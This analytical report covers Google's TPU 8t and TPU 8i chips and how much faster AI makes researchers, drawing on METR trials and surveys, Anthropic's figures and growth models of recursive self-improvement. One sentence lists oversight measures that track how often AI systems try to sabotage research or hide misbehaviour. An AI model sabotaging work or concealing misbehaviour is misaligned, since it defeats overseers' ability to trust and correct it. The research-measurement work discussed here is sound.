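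| 8-bit speed per superpod | 42.5 exaflops | 60.5 exaflops (calculated) | 1.4x |
| Speed per superpod as advertised | 42.5 exaflops (8-bit) | 121 exaflops (4-bit) | 2.8x |

At equal precision, the gain is about 1.4x. A developer gets the full 2.8x only if the whole training run uses 4-bit arithmetic. Gupta and Mugazambi claim that large models keep their accuracy at this precision. Training still keeps a 32-bit master copy of the model's weights, because each step changes a weight by a tiny amount that 4-bit rounding could erase. Other parts of the calculation may also need more bits. If 70% of the arithmetic runs at 4 bits and the rest at 8, a run takes 65% as long as it would entirely at 8 bits (0.7/2 + 0.3), and the new superpod is 2.2 times as fast as the old one.

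Google's claims about cost and power probably also compare 4-bit with 8-bit arithmetic. Gupta and Mugazambi put the improvement in training performance per dollar at up to 2.7x, which is also the ratio of the two chips' advertised speeds. If that figure does mix the two formats, the gain at 8 bits is about half as large, or 1.4x, slightly less than the 1.49x a year that Epoch AI finds for AI chips in general. The claimed improvement in performance per watt is up to 2x, and halving it would leave no gain for a developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic.

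### How long a large training run takes

The length of a run depends on the speed the chips achieve in practice:

days = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

Peak speed is in operations per second, and utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into training the model. The table assumes 40% utilisation and a training run of 10^27 FLOP, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. It ignores time lost to failures.

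| Chips | Ironwood, 8-bit | TPU 8t, 8-bit | TPU 8t, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One superpod | 681 days | 478 days | 239 days |
| Ten superpods | 68 days | 48 days | 24 days |
| 134,000 chips | 47 days | 34 days | 17 days |
| One million chips | 6.3 days | 4.6 days | 2.3 days |

A chip loses most of the unused 60% while waiting for numbers from its own memory, results from other chips or new training data. Some steps, such as rescaling values between layers, also run on slower circuits than the large matrix multiplications. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, TPU 8t can do more of these steps while the multiplications continue, and it loads data from storage without passing it through the host processor.

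However, keeping a chip busy is harder at 4 bits. TPU 8t can do 2.7 times as many operations per second as Ironwood, but its memory delivers 11% fewer bytes per second. Each byte holds two 4-bit numbers, which partly makes up for this. To stay fully busy, the chip still has to do about 1.5 times as many operations with each number it reads as Ironwood does. If utilisation fell from 40% to 30% as a result, the run on one superpod would take 319 days instead of 239.

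Vahdat says that Google built TPU 8t to cut the development of frontier models from months to weeks. That is roughly right for a training run of fixed size. A run of 10^27 FLOP on ten superpods takes just over two months with Ironwood, seven weeks with TPU 8t at 8 bits, and three and a half weeks at 4 bits. But development also includes experiments, RL and testing, which don't all speed up by the same factor. Frontier runs are also getting larger. If their size grows fivefold in a year, as the trend for training compute implies, the next run takes 120 days on ten TPU 8t superpods even at 4 bits, nearly twice as long as the smaller run took on Ironwood.

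*What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) makes its claim about months and weeks for a cluster of more than a million chips. At that size, the number of chips matters far more than the generation, since a million Ironwood chips would finish the training run in about six days.

### Failures and the million-chip cluster

Large clusters lose training time to broken hardware. Google says it engineered TPU 8t to target more than 97% "goodput", its term for the share of time a cluster spends productively training. This figure is a goal rather than a measured result, and it becomes harder to reach as the cluster grows.

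Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average, and each failure stops the whole run until the cluster has reloaded its last saved state. That state can be up to hundreds of terabytes, according to StorageReview. Reloading 300 terabytes takes five minutes at 1 terabyte a second, and 30 seconds at the 10 terabytes a second of Google's new storage system.

| Chips (illustrative) | Average time between failures | Time lost with 5-minute stops | Time lost with 30-second stops |
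|---|---|---|---|
| 9,600 | 4.6 hours | 2% | 0.2% |
| 134,000 | 20 minutes | 20% | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6 minutes | 66% | 16% |

With the faster storage, a cluster of 134,000 chips could just meet the 97% target if it saved its state often enough to have little work to repeat after a failure. A million chips would need a way to keep running through most failures. Google uses optical switches for this. They redirect light between fibres to bypass a broken chip or link, which can take only milliseconds, according to StorageReview.

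The network also limits how developers can divide a run. Each TPU 8t can exchange 19.2 terabits a second with other chips in its superpod, but only 0.4 with chips in other superpods, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026). Developers therefore use a single superpod for the parts of the calculation that constantly exchange data. Several superpods can each train a copy of the model on different text and combine their adjustments after every step, which takes much less traffic. But with more copies, each step averages over more text, and eventually the extra text barely improves the step.

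Google's newest network connects up to 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or 14 superpods, in one data centre. Vahdat and Lohmeyer say a cluster of over a million would extend across several sites. Electricity is one reason to divide a cluster that large between sites. Anthropic's first large TPU deal covers up to a million chips and about one gigawatt, which implies roughly a kilowatt per chip. At that rate, a million chips would need about as much power as one of the world's largest AI data centres has.

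TechRadar's *Google Cloud unveils eighth-generation TPUs built to support an agentic era* (2026) reports that Google staff at the launch called the million-chip cluster theoretical. Techzine's *Google presents TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips; splits training and inference* (2026) rejects that description and says the cluster is the architecture for Google's own training capacity in the coming years. The accounts are compatible if one describes the present and the other a plan. StorageReview reported that no deployment had reached a million chips.

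At 8 bits and 40% utilisation, a million TPU 8t chips could do about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. If the record for training compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, it will reach that level in late 2027. If Google has a million-chip cluster working then, the cluster would only keep training compute on its existing trend.

### Why memory limits serving

Chips that serve a model spend much of their time reading weights and caches, because each request produces one token at a time. In training, a chip processes many tokens at once and can use each weight it reads for all of them.

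The weights of a model with 5 trillion parameters take up 2,500 GB at 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter. That fills about nine TPU 8i chips, which have 288 GB of memory each, before the chips store any context. At 8 bits, the weights would need 18 chips.

The largest models are usually mixtures of experts, which contain many specialised sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. Most of the parameters are therefore unused for any given token, but all of them have to stay in memory because the next token may need different experts.

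Nine chips can hold the 5-trillion-parameter model, but running it on so few would be very expensive because almost no memory remains for requests. The table compares this model with one ten times as large, assuming a cache of 10 GB per request.

| TPU 8i chips in the group (illustrative) | Requests per chip, 5 trillion parameters | Requests per chip, 50 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | Does not fit |
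| 16 | 13 | Does not fit |
| 128 | 27 | 9 |
| 1,024 | 29 | 26 |

Customers share the cost of the chips, so each request costs less when each chip serves more customers. In a linked group of 128 chips, a request to the larger model costs about three times as much as one to the smaller model. In a group of 1,024, it costs about 8% more, because the weights take up a small part of the group's total memory. Linking more memory into one group therefore makes much larger models affordable to serve.

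The arithmetic hardly matters in this example. If each token uses 250 billion of the 5 trillion parameters, with two operations per parameter, 29 requests at 20 tokens a second need about 3% of a TPU 8i's peak speed. (The estimate leaves out the arithmetic on the cache.)

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, limits how quickly each customer gets an answer. A TPU 8i with full memory takes 33 milliseconds to read all of it. When many requests run together, the chips must read nearly all of their memory for each round of tokens, so each request can receive at most 30 tokens a second. Ironwood has less memory to read, so its limit is 38 tokens a second.

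| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.4 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Time to read all memory | 26 ms | 33 ms | 33 ms |

TPU 8i has 1.5 times Ironwood's memory but only 1.2 times its bandwidth, so where bandwidth is the limit, the new memory raises output per chip by about 20%. Google claims 80% better performance per dollar. The rest of that gain has to come from other changes or from a lower cost per chip. A Bank of America analyst cited by Tom's Hardware thinks Google could cut the cost per chip by up to 30% by adding MediaTek as a design partner alongside Broadcom.

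TPU 8i also changes the network. When experts sit on many chips, every token has to travel between them. In Ironwood's grid-like network, a message crossing a group of 1,024 chips may need 16 hops from chip to chip, while in TPU 8i's it needs at most seven. Gupta and Mugazambi claim that this improves latency, the time a user waits, by up to 50% for communication-heavy work.

Google also tripled the small, very fast memory on the chip to 384 megabytes. Vahdat and Lohmeyer's claim that this lets massive caches stay entirely on the chip can be true for short contexts, but not for an agent's long job. At 29 requests per chip, each would have 13 megabytes of the fast memory, about a thousandth of a 10 GB cache, so most of a long cache still has to sit in the slower main memory. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* describes new software that moves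 caches to the host computer's memory, which could free space while an agent waits for a program to finish.

A TPU 8i superpod has 295 terabytes of linked memory, far less than the 1,770 terabytes in the Ironwood groups of 9,216 chips that Google also sells. Techzine's comparison shows a sixfold increase, from 49 terabytes, because it uses an Ironwood group of only 256 chips. TPU 8i makes communication within a large group faster, which makes the group more useful for serving.

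### Cheaper serving and reinforcement learning

Google intends TPU 8i for RL as well as for serving customers, since generating the model's attempts at tasks during RL is inference. Suppose these attempts account for 70% of the cost of RL and weight updates for 30%. If the same money buys 1.8 times as many attempts, the same amount of RL costs 69% as much (0.7/1.8 + 0.3), so a developer can do about 1.45 times as much RL on the same budget.

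Latency matters separately, because more chips can't shorten a single attempt. An agent that writes a million tokens at 30 a second takes over nine hours, plus any time its programs take to run. If the developer runs 100 rounds one after another, and each round waits for such an attempt, RL takes 39 days. If communication makes up half of the time per token and a better network halves that communication time, the 100 rounds take 29 days. Developers can also overlap rounds, but the later attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

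A laboratory can also run 1.8 times as many research agents for the same money, and each finishes sooner if it generates tokens faster. Cheaper tokens don't reduce the number of training chips that the agents' experiments need.

### From announcement to released model

These gains reach models slowly. Vahdat told ITPro that Google had been working on TPU 8t and TPU 8i for two years before it announced them. ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026) quotes a statement in which Google calls chip design a "multi-year process" and says it can deliver new systems around an existing chip much faster.

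After Google announces a TPU, customers wait again before they can rent it. Google announced Ironwood on 9 April 2025, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces major computing boost with Ironwood chip, new hypercomputer upgrades* (2025), and began renting it out about seven months later. By mid-November 2026, customers had been waiting almost as long for TPU 8t and TPU 8i. Google had promised these chips for "later this year", so they were not yet late.

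After that, a developer has to install many chips, then train and test the model. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. If it trained the model mainly on Ironwood, nearly 18 months passed between the chip's announcement and the model's. The same interval would put the first model trained mainly on TPU 8t in October 2027. This estimate is rough, because Google can use its own chips before it rents them to anyone, and published accounts differ on which generation trained Gemini 4.

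Models can also improve much faster than chip generations change. Google released Argon widely on 13 October and announced a stronger successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, about two weeks later, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Google released Carbon more widely in November, according to its *See what 5 builders are making with Gemini 4 Carbon*. No cloud customer could yet rent a TPU 8t, and two weeks is too short for new hardware to explain the difference between the models.

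A new generation also starts as a small part of a company's capacity. If a third of Google's chips were TPU 8t and the rest Ironwood, the average speed per chip at 8 bits would be only 12% higher than with Ironwood alone. If the new chips ran at 4 bits, it would be 58% higher. Google would gain more from having more chips than from having faster ones, unless it bought the new chips only to replace old ones.

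Public information about Anthropic's use of TPUs is clearer on the size of its contracts than on which Claude models used which chips. In November 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic planned to use up to a million TPUs to run and expand the Claude models. About one gigawatt of capacity was due to come online in 2026. In April 2026, a Broadcom filing formalised a further 3.5 gigawatts, starting in 2027.

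The second contract would raise the total to 4.5 gigawatts, but the growth rate depends on how quickly the capacity arrives. If all 3.5 gigawatts came online during 2027, Anthropic's TPU capacity would grow 4.5x in a year. If it grew at a constant rate over three years instead, it would grow 1.65x a year, slower than the yearly doubling in the power needs of leading AI supercomputers. Anthropic also uses other chips. TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* (2026) quotes an analyst who points to an entire data centre of Amazon's Trainium chips running Anthropic's work.

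Vahdat (2026) reports in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that Google has nearly 100 TPU customers, some with the chips in their own data centres. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Meta could rent 500,000 to 800,000 TPUs by 2027 if its first tests go well. These contracts determine which companies get the chips, but they speed up AI progress as a whole only if they lead manufacturers to produce more.

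### Whether TPUs are improving faster

The table compares several generations to show whether TPU 8t changed the pace. It covers the chips that Google joins into its largest superpods. The figures for the two oldest chips come from the same Google tutorial as Trillium's speed. The last column compares each superpod with the one before it in the same number format.

| Chip | Year | Superpod speed as advertised | Growth a year as advertised | Growth a year, same format |
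|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 1.1 exaflops (16-bit) | | |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 4.1 exaflops (16-bit) | 1.9x | 1.9x |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 42.5 exaflops (8-bit) | 3.2x | 2.3x |
| TPU 8t | 2026 | 121 exaflops (4-bit) | 2.8x | 1.4x |

TPU 8t did not increase the growth rate on either measure. The advertised speed grew slightly more slowly than in the two years before, and speed in the same format grew much more slowly. A yearly factor of 2.8 gives a doubling every eight months, while 1.4 gives one about every two years. The last row covers a single year and dates TPU 8t from its announcement, so a late delivery would lower both rates further.

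Ironwood is about 2.5 times as fast as Trillium when both use the same number format. ITPro reported that Ironwood had five times the computing power of Trillium, but that figure compares Ironwood's 8-bit speed with Trillium's 16-bit speed.

Google could still make its total capacity grow faster by buying more TPUs, and Broadcom's shipments rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026. But the chips themselves have less room to repeat their recent gains. A superpod's advertised speed rose 29-fold between TPU v5p and TPU 8t, and a factor of four came from using 4 bits per number instead of 16. Another fourfold cut would leave one bit per number, which can represent only two values.

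## How much faster AI makes researchers

When serving gets cheaper, a laboratory can run more AI agents for the same money. The speedup in research depends on how much more its researchers achieve with them. Uplift is a person's or an organisation's research output with AI divided by what it would be without AI, so an uplift of 2 means twice the output.

People often confuse four quantities when they discuss uplift:

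- the speed of one task, or how much sooner a person finishes it with AI
- the amount of code a person produces
- the value of everything a person produces
- the pace at which a whole laboratory's models improve, which also depends on its chips

In an example from METR (2026), a large gain in coding speed produces a much smaller gain in the value of the work. A software engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Each document takes an hour, with or without AI. In one version of the example, AI cuts the time per pull request from one hour to half an hour, and in the other from five hours to one. METR models the value of the day's work as the square root of the product of the two counts, documents and pull requests, so neither is worth much without the other.

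| Effect of AI | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written in a day | 2x | 5x |
| Speed on the work the engineer did before AI | 1.33x | 1.67x |
| Value of the day's work | 1.41x | 2.24x |
| Speed on the work the engineer does with AI | 1.5x | 3x |

In the second version, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests a day, which together are worth 2.24 times as much as the old day's work. Without AI they would take 24 hours, so the engineer could truthfully claim to work three times as fast, though nobody would have spent 24 hours on that mix of work.

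METR calls a job that people do only because AI has made it take little effort a "Cadillac task". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes over 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic lists the fixes among work that would not have been done without AI, so they were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

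METR ranks the gain in value between the two gains in speed, assuming that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. Its own trials give reason to doubt that people know this.

### METR's two trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers first listed their tasks, and then, for nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Fixing the tasks in advance avoided a problem in other studies that had counted lines of code or completed changes, since AI can increase both without making anyone more productive.

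Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would reduce the time by nearly 40%.

The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor, which fewer than half of them had used before. They also knew their projects unusually well, and the projects had very high standards for new code. The developers' mistaken beliefs matter more today, because much of the later evidence on uplift comes from people's own reports.

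METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). With AI, the original developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change, so AI may have had no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

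One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has one such task and eight smaller ones, each of which takes 2 hours without AI and 1.8 with it. If the developer submits only the small tasks, the trial shows a time saving of 10%, but the saving across all nine tasks is 54% (16.4 hours instead of 36).

METR concludes that its raw results probably understate the gain and that newer tools do speed developers up. The first trial may have had some of the same bias. In the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. But developers choose what to withhold by how much they expect AI to help, and those expectations were badly wrong in the first trial, so the missing tasks may not be the ones on which AI helps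 most.

Agents also make time harder to measure, because a developer who works on something else while an agent runs can't easily say how long either job took. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials with fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last design would give developers less reason to hold back tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part.

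### What workers report and what their transcripts contain

Surveys are cheaper than trials, and they let researchers ask about value directly. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. In one version, METR asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. In another, it asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them.

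Even the lower figures may be too high. Looking back, the respondents put their value uplift in March 2025 at 1.3x. At about that time, the developers in the first trial believed AI cut their time by 20%, a 1.25x speedup, when it was slowing them down. METR's staff, who know that result well, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

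Transcripts record work with AI without relying on people's memory. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from January in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each job, and METR divided this by the time its staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across staff. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average.

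METR regards these ratios as rough upper limits on uplift. The language model's time estimates were usually longer than those of people who judged the same work. In a small sample from one staff member, tasks they would not have done without AI accounted for 47% of the estimated time.

The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. Suppose a researcher spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would take 20 hours instead of eight, so the speedup is 2.5 times. But if the researcher also split the day evenly before AI, the work from one of those earlier days would now take five hours instead of eight, a speedup of only 1.6 times.

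### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published more figures about AI's part in its research than most companies, but each measures something different.

| Figure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of code | Part of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 |
| Code per engineer | Lines merged per engineer per day | 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
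| Mythos Preview survey | Research staff's estimates of their output with the model, compared with no AI | Median of 4x in March 2026 |
| R&D Automation Index | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February |

Claude's share of the code doesn't show how much more code Anthropic produces. If engineers wrote as much as before and Claude added seven times that amount, the total would be eight times as large and Claude's share would be 87.5%. But if Claude only took over most of the typing, its share could exceed 80% without any increase in the total. The figure for code per engineer shows that the total rose. Anthropic warns that eight times the code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

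The Mythos Preview survey comes closer to measuring uplift. Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams about the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless of AI. This should exclude Cadillac tasks if people answer the question as written. METR suspects respondents to Anthropic's surveys may think of their current tasks instead, which would make the answers too high. Anthropic also expects the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4x.

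The R&D Automation Index measures how much of the work AI does. Its scale, developed by Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement), as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level at which Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

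According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If the models exaggerate Claude's role, Claude leads less than 26% of the work.

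A rise from under 1% to 26% is more than four and a half doublings in six months, but the trend can't continue for long, because two more doublings would take the share past 100%. The index may also exaggerate the speed of the change, because a task adds nothing to the share until it reaches AL4. A modest improvement that moves many tasks from AL3 to AL4 therefore produces a large jump.

The 26% also isn't a measure of uplift. If the tasks Claude leads once took 26% of researchers' time and now take none, and everything else takes as long as before, the same work takes 74% as long, an uplift of 1.35. Claude's help with other tasks would raise the uplift, and the time people spend supervising Claude would lower it.

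### Estimating uplift from the amount of code

In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated researcher uplift at Anthropic from the eightfold rise in code. The conclusion is his own, and others at METR disagree with it. He assumes that research output depends on code and on all other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and combines them with a formula that economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function:

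research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor of M and the amount of other work stays the same, the uplift is M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.83. The value of the engineer's day in METR's example follows the same formula.

Kwa also tested what happens if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than this formula assumes. The result stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 in most plausible cases. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will shift their time from coding to that work. At the lower end of Kwa's range, they spend 17% of their time coding, and AI must make each hour of coding 23 times as productive to produce eight times the code. At the upper end, where code can replace much of the other work, they spend 83% of their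 time coding, and each hour needs to be only 4.8 times as productive.

The estimate depends much more on β. Kwa set it to 50% because that was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The table applies his formula to other values of β.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Uplift if useful code rose 8x | Uplift if useful code rose 4.4x |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
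| 50% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.8 |

The last column adjusts for the possibility that AI writes longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, and dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4. This correction is very uncertain, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57, because it comes from ten developers using older models. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the recent growth. Anthropic's code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it, and then more than tripled.

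In another variant, Kwa assumes that AI helps less with high-stakes code, where each line tends to be more valuable. He takes the gain in speed on high-stakes code to be the cube root of the gain on low-stakes code, so a 27-fold gain on low-stakes code would mean a threefold gain on high-stakes code. The uplift is then between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of their coding time researchers spent on low-stakes code before AI. This is lower than 2.83 because more of the new code is low-stakes and therefore tends to be less valuable. Correcting for longer code as well lowers the range to 1.84 to 2.08.

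Even this may be too high if much of the new code is barely useful. Kwa mentions a tool nobody would have written by hand, which METR staff made to diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks. People may also spend more time coding because working with AI is fun. The model assumes researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, so it would overstate the value of such code.

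Other omissions make the estimate too low. Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift in the basic version would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. His central estimate is about 2.5.

Kwa argues that an uplift below 2 would require large effects from longer code, barely useful code or poorly chosen work. That conclusion depends on researchers having spent half their time coding before AI (β = 50%). If they spent only a third, eight times as much code would give an uplift of exactly 2 without any of these effects.

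### If the fourfold gain were real

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines uplift strictly, as how many times faster Anthropic's employees would have to do everything, including thinking and meetings, for the company to be as well off without AI as it is now with it. Making everyone four times as fast is worth much more than employing four times as many people, because larger teams need more coordination and extra people can't do much to shorten work in which each step depends on the last.

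Under this definition, Redwood estimates that a fourfold uplift would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, not far below the doubling that Anthropic uses as a risk threshold. The post's author would then expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four, mostly because such an uplift would imply that models are already more capable than the author had thought. Faster progress afterwards accounts for only a little of the change.

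Redwood estimates the uplift at about 1.55, with low confidence, and suspects that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. The survey result could still be right, but a result with such large consequences needs better evidence than a poll whose details are mostly unpublished. Redwood wants Anthropic to publish the exact question, how long people spent answering it, and the company's own view of the uplift.

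METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report to support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its review, METR objected to the small sample, the broad answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The staff surveys in Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, so one answer changes the result by more than five percentage points.

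METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's argument leaves out how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests of the model. For future surveys, it recommends larger samples and questions about value instead of speed. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more objectively than the people using the tools.

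### Other ways to track the automation of research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for companies, governments and outside researchers. Two are staff surveys and benchmarks of research skills. Four concern human oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour. The table lists the other eight, with a difficulty for each.

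| Measure | What it could reveal | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time, recorded by software | Which kinds of work AI has taken over | Privacy |
| Trials of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks | Whether people still improve the result | High cost, and results that depend on the participants' skill |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance | Whether methods are improving faster | Methods also improve without AI's help |
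| Division of computing power between activities | A shift towards running research agents | Companies need a way to classify each use |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | The share also rises if chips become more expensive |
| Number of researchers and differences in their performance | Whether a laboratory needs fewer people, or AI helps some far more than others | Hiring changes for many other reasons |
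| AI's role in major decisions, such as which training runs to start | Whether AI has moved from carrying out research to directing it | Staff may misjudge AI's influence |
| List of actions AI systems may take without approval | How much independence a company gives its agents | Agents may rarely use a permission |

Records of how researchers spend their time would improve Kwa's estimate most directly. The share of time they now spend coding would show how easily code replaces other work. The estimate depends more on the share they spent coding before AI, which Anthropic would have to reconstruct from older records or from memory.

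## From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers who get twice as much done don't make AI progress twice as fast. Much of the progress comes from buying more chips, and experiments take computing time no matter how quickly someone writes the code. Methods also get harder to improve as the easier ideas run out. Economists' standard model of research can include all of these effects.

### The standard model

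The model goes back to work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. One way to write it is

growth rate of A = c × R^a × A^(−b)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research input and c is a constant. The exponent a sets how much the growth rate rises with extra research, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. If b is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless research input also grows.

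Efficiency can therefore grow at a steady rate only if research input keeps growing, and the two rates are linked:

growth rate of A = (a/b) × growth rate of R

The ratio a/b is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. If efficiency and research input both triple every year, the return is 1.

Research input has so far depended mostly on how many people and chips companies pay for. If AI did all the research, research input would depend on A. In the simplest case, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A turns R^a × A^(−b) into A^(a − b). The exponent is positive if a/b is above 1, so growth speeds up as methods improve even though ideas are getting harder to find, whereas growth slows if a/b is below 1.

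Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one version of the example, and 1.5 times as many in the other.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (3x) | Months | Papers needed (1.5x) | Months |
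|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. In the first, where the returns to research are 0.63, progress slows because the work per doubling grows faster than the workforce. In the second, where the returns are 1.7, progress speeds up because the workforce grows faster. Taken literally, the second version would reach infinite efficiency after eight months, so the formula must fail before then.

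### Experiments as a second input

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. The Cobb-Douglas formula that Kwa used for code and other work can also combine labour with experiment compute:

R = labour^w × experiment compute^(1 − w)

If labour and compute count equally, labour's weight w is 0.5, and a fourfold labour uplift doubles research input (√4 = 2). The same uplift multiplies research input by about 1.6 if w is one third, and by about 1.4 if w is a quarter.

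If a company divides its budget to produce the most research, each input's weight equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which suggests a weight near one third for labor. Companies that expect AI to replace some of their researchers may divide their budgets differently now.

### What faster research does to the doubling time

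In the illustrative example used since the start, training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x. These are 2.32 and 1.58 doublings a year. If efficiency improves m times as fast as usual, the doubling time of effective compute in months is

T = 12 / (2.32 + 1.58 × m)

If m is 2, efficiency grows 9x a year and T falls from 3.1 to 2.2 months, as in the earlier case. Halving T would require an m of about 3.5, or efficiency growth of 45x a year.

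The table applies this to the estimates by Redwood, Kwa and the Mythos Preview survey of uplift at Anthropic, and to one much larger uplift. It assumes that AI affects only labour and that a is 1, which means the pace rises in proportion to research input.

| Labour uplift | Pace of efficiency gains, w = 1/2 | Doubling time | Pace of efficiency gains, w = 1/3 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
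| None | 1x | 3.1 months | 1x | 3.1 months |
| 1.55 (Redwood) | 1.2x | 2.8 months | 1.2x | 2.9 months |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 1.6x | 2.5 months | 1.4x | 2.7 months |
| 4 (survey) | 2x | 2.2 months | 1.6x | 2.5 months |
| 12 | 3.5x | 1.5 months | 2.3x | 2.0 months |

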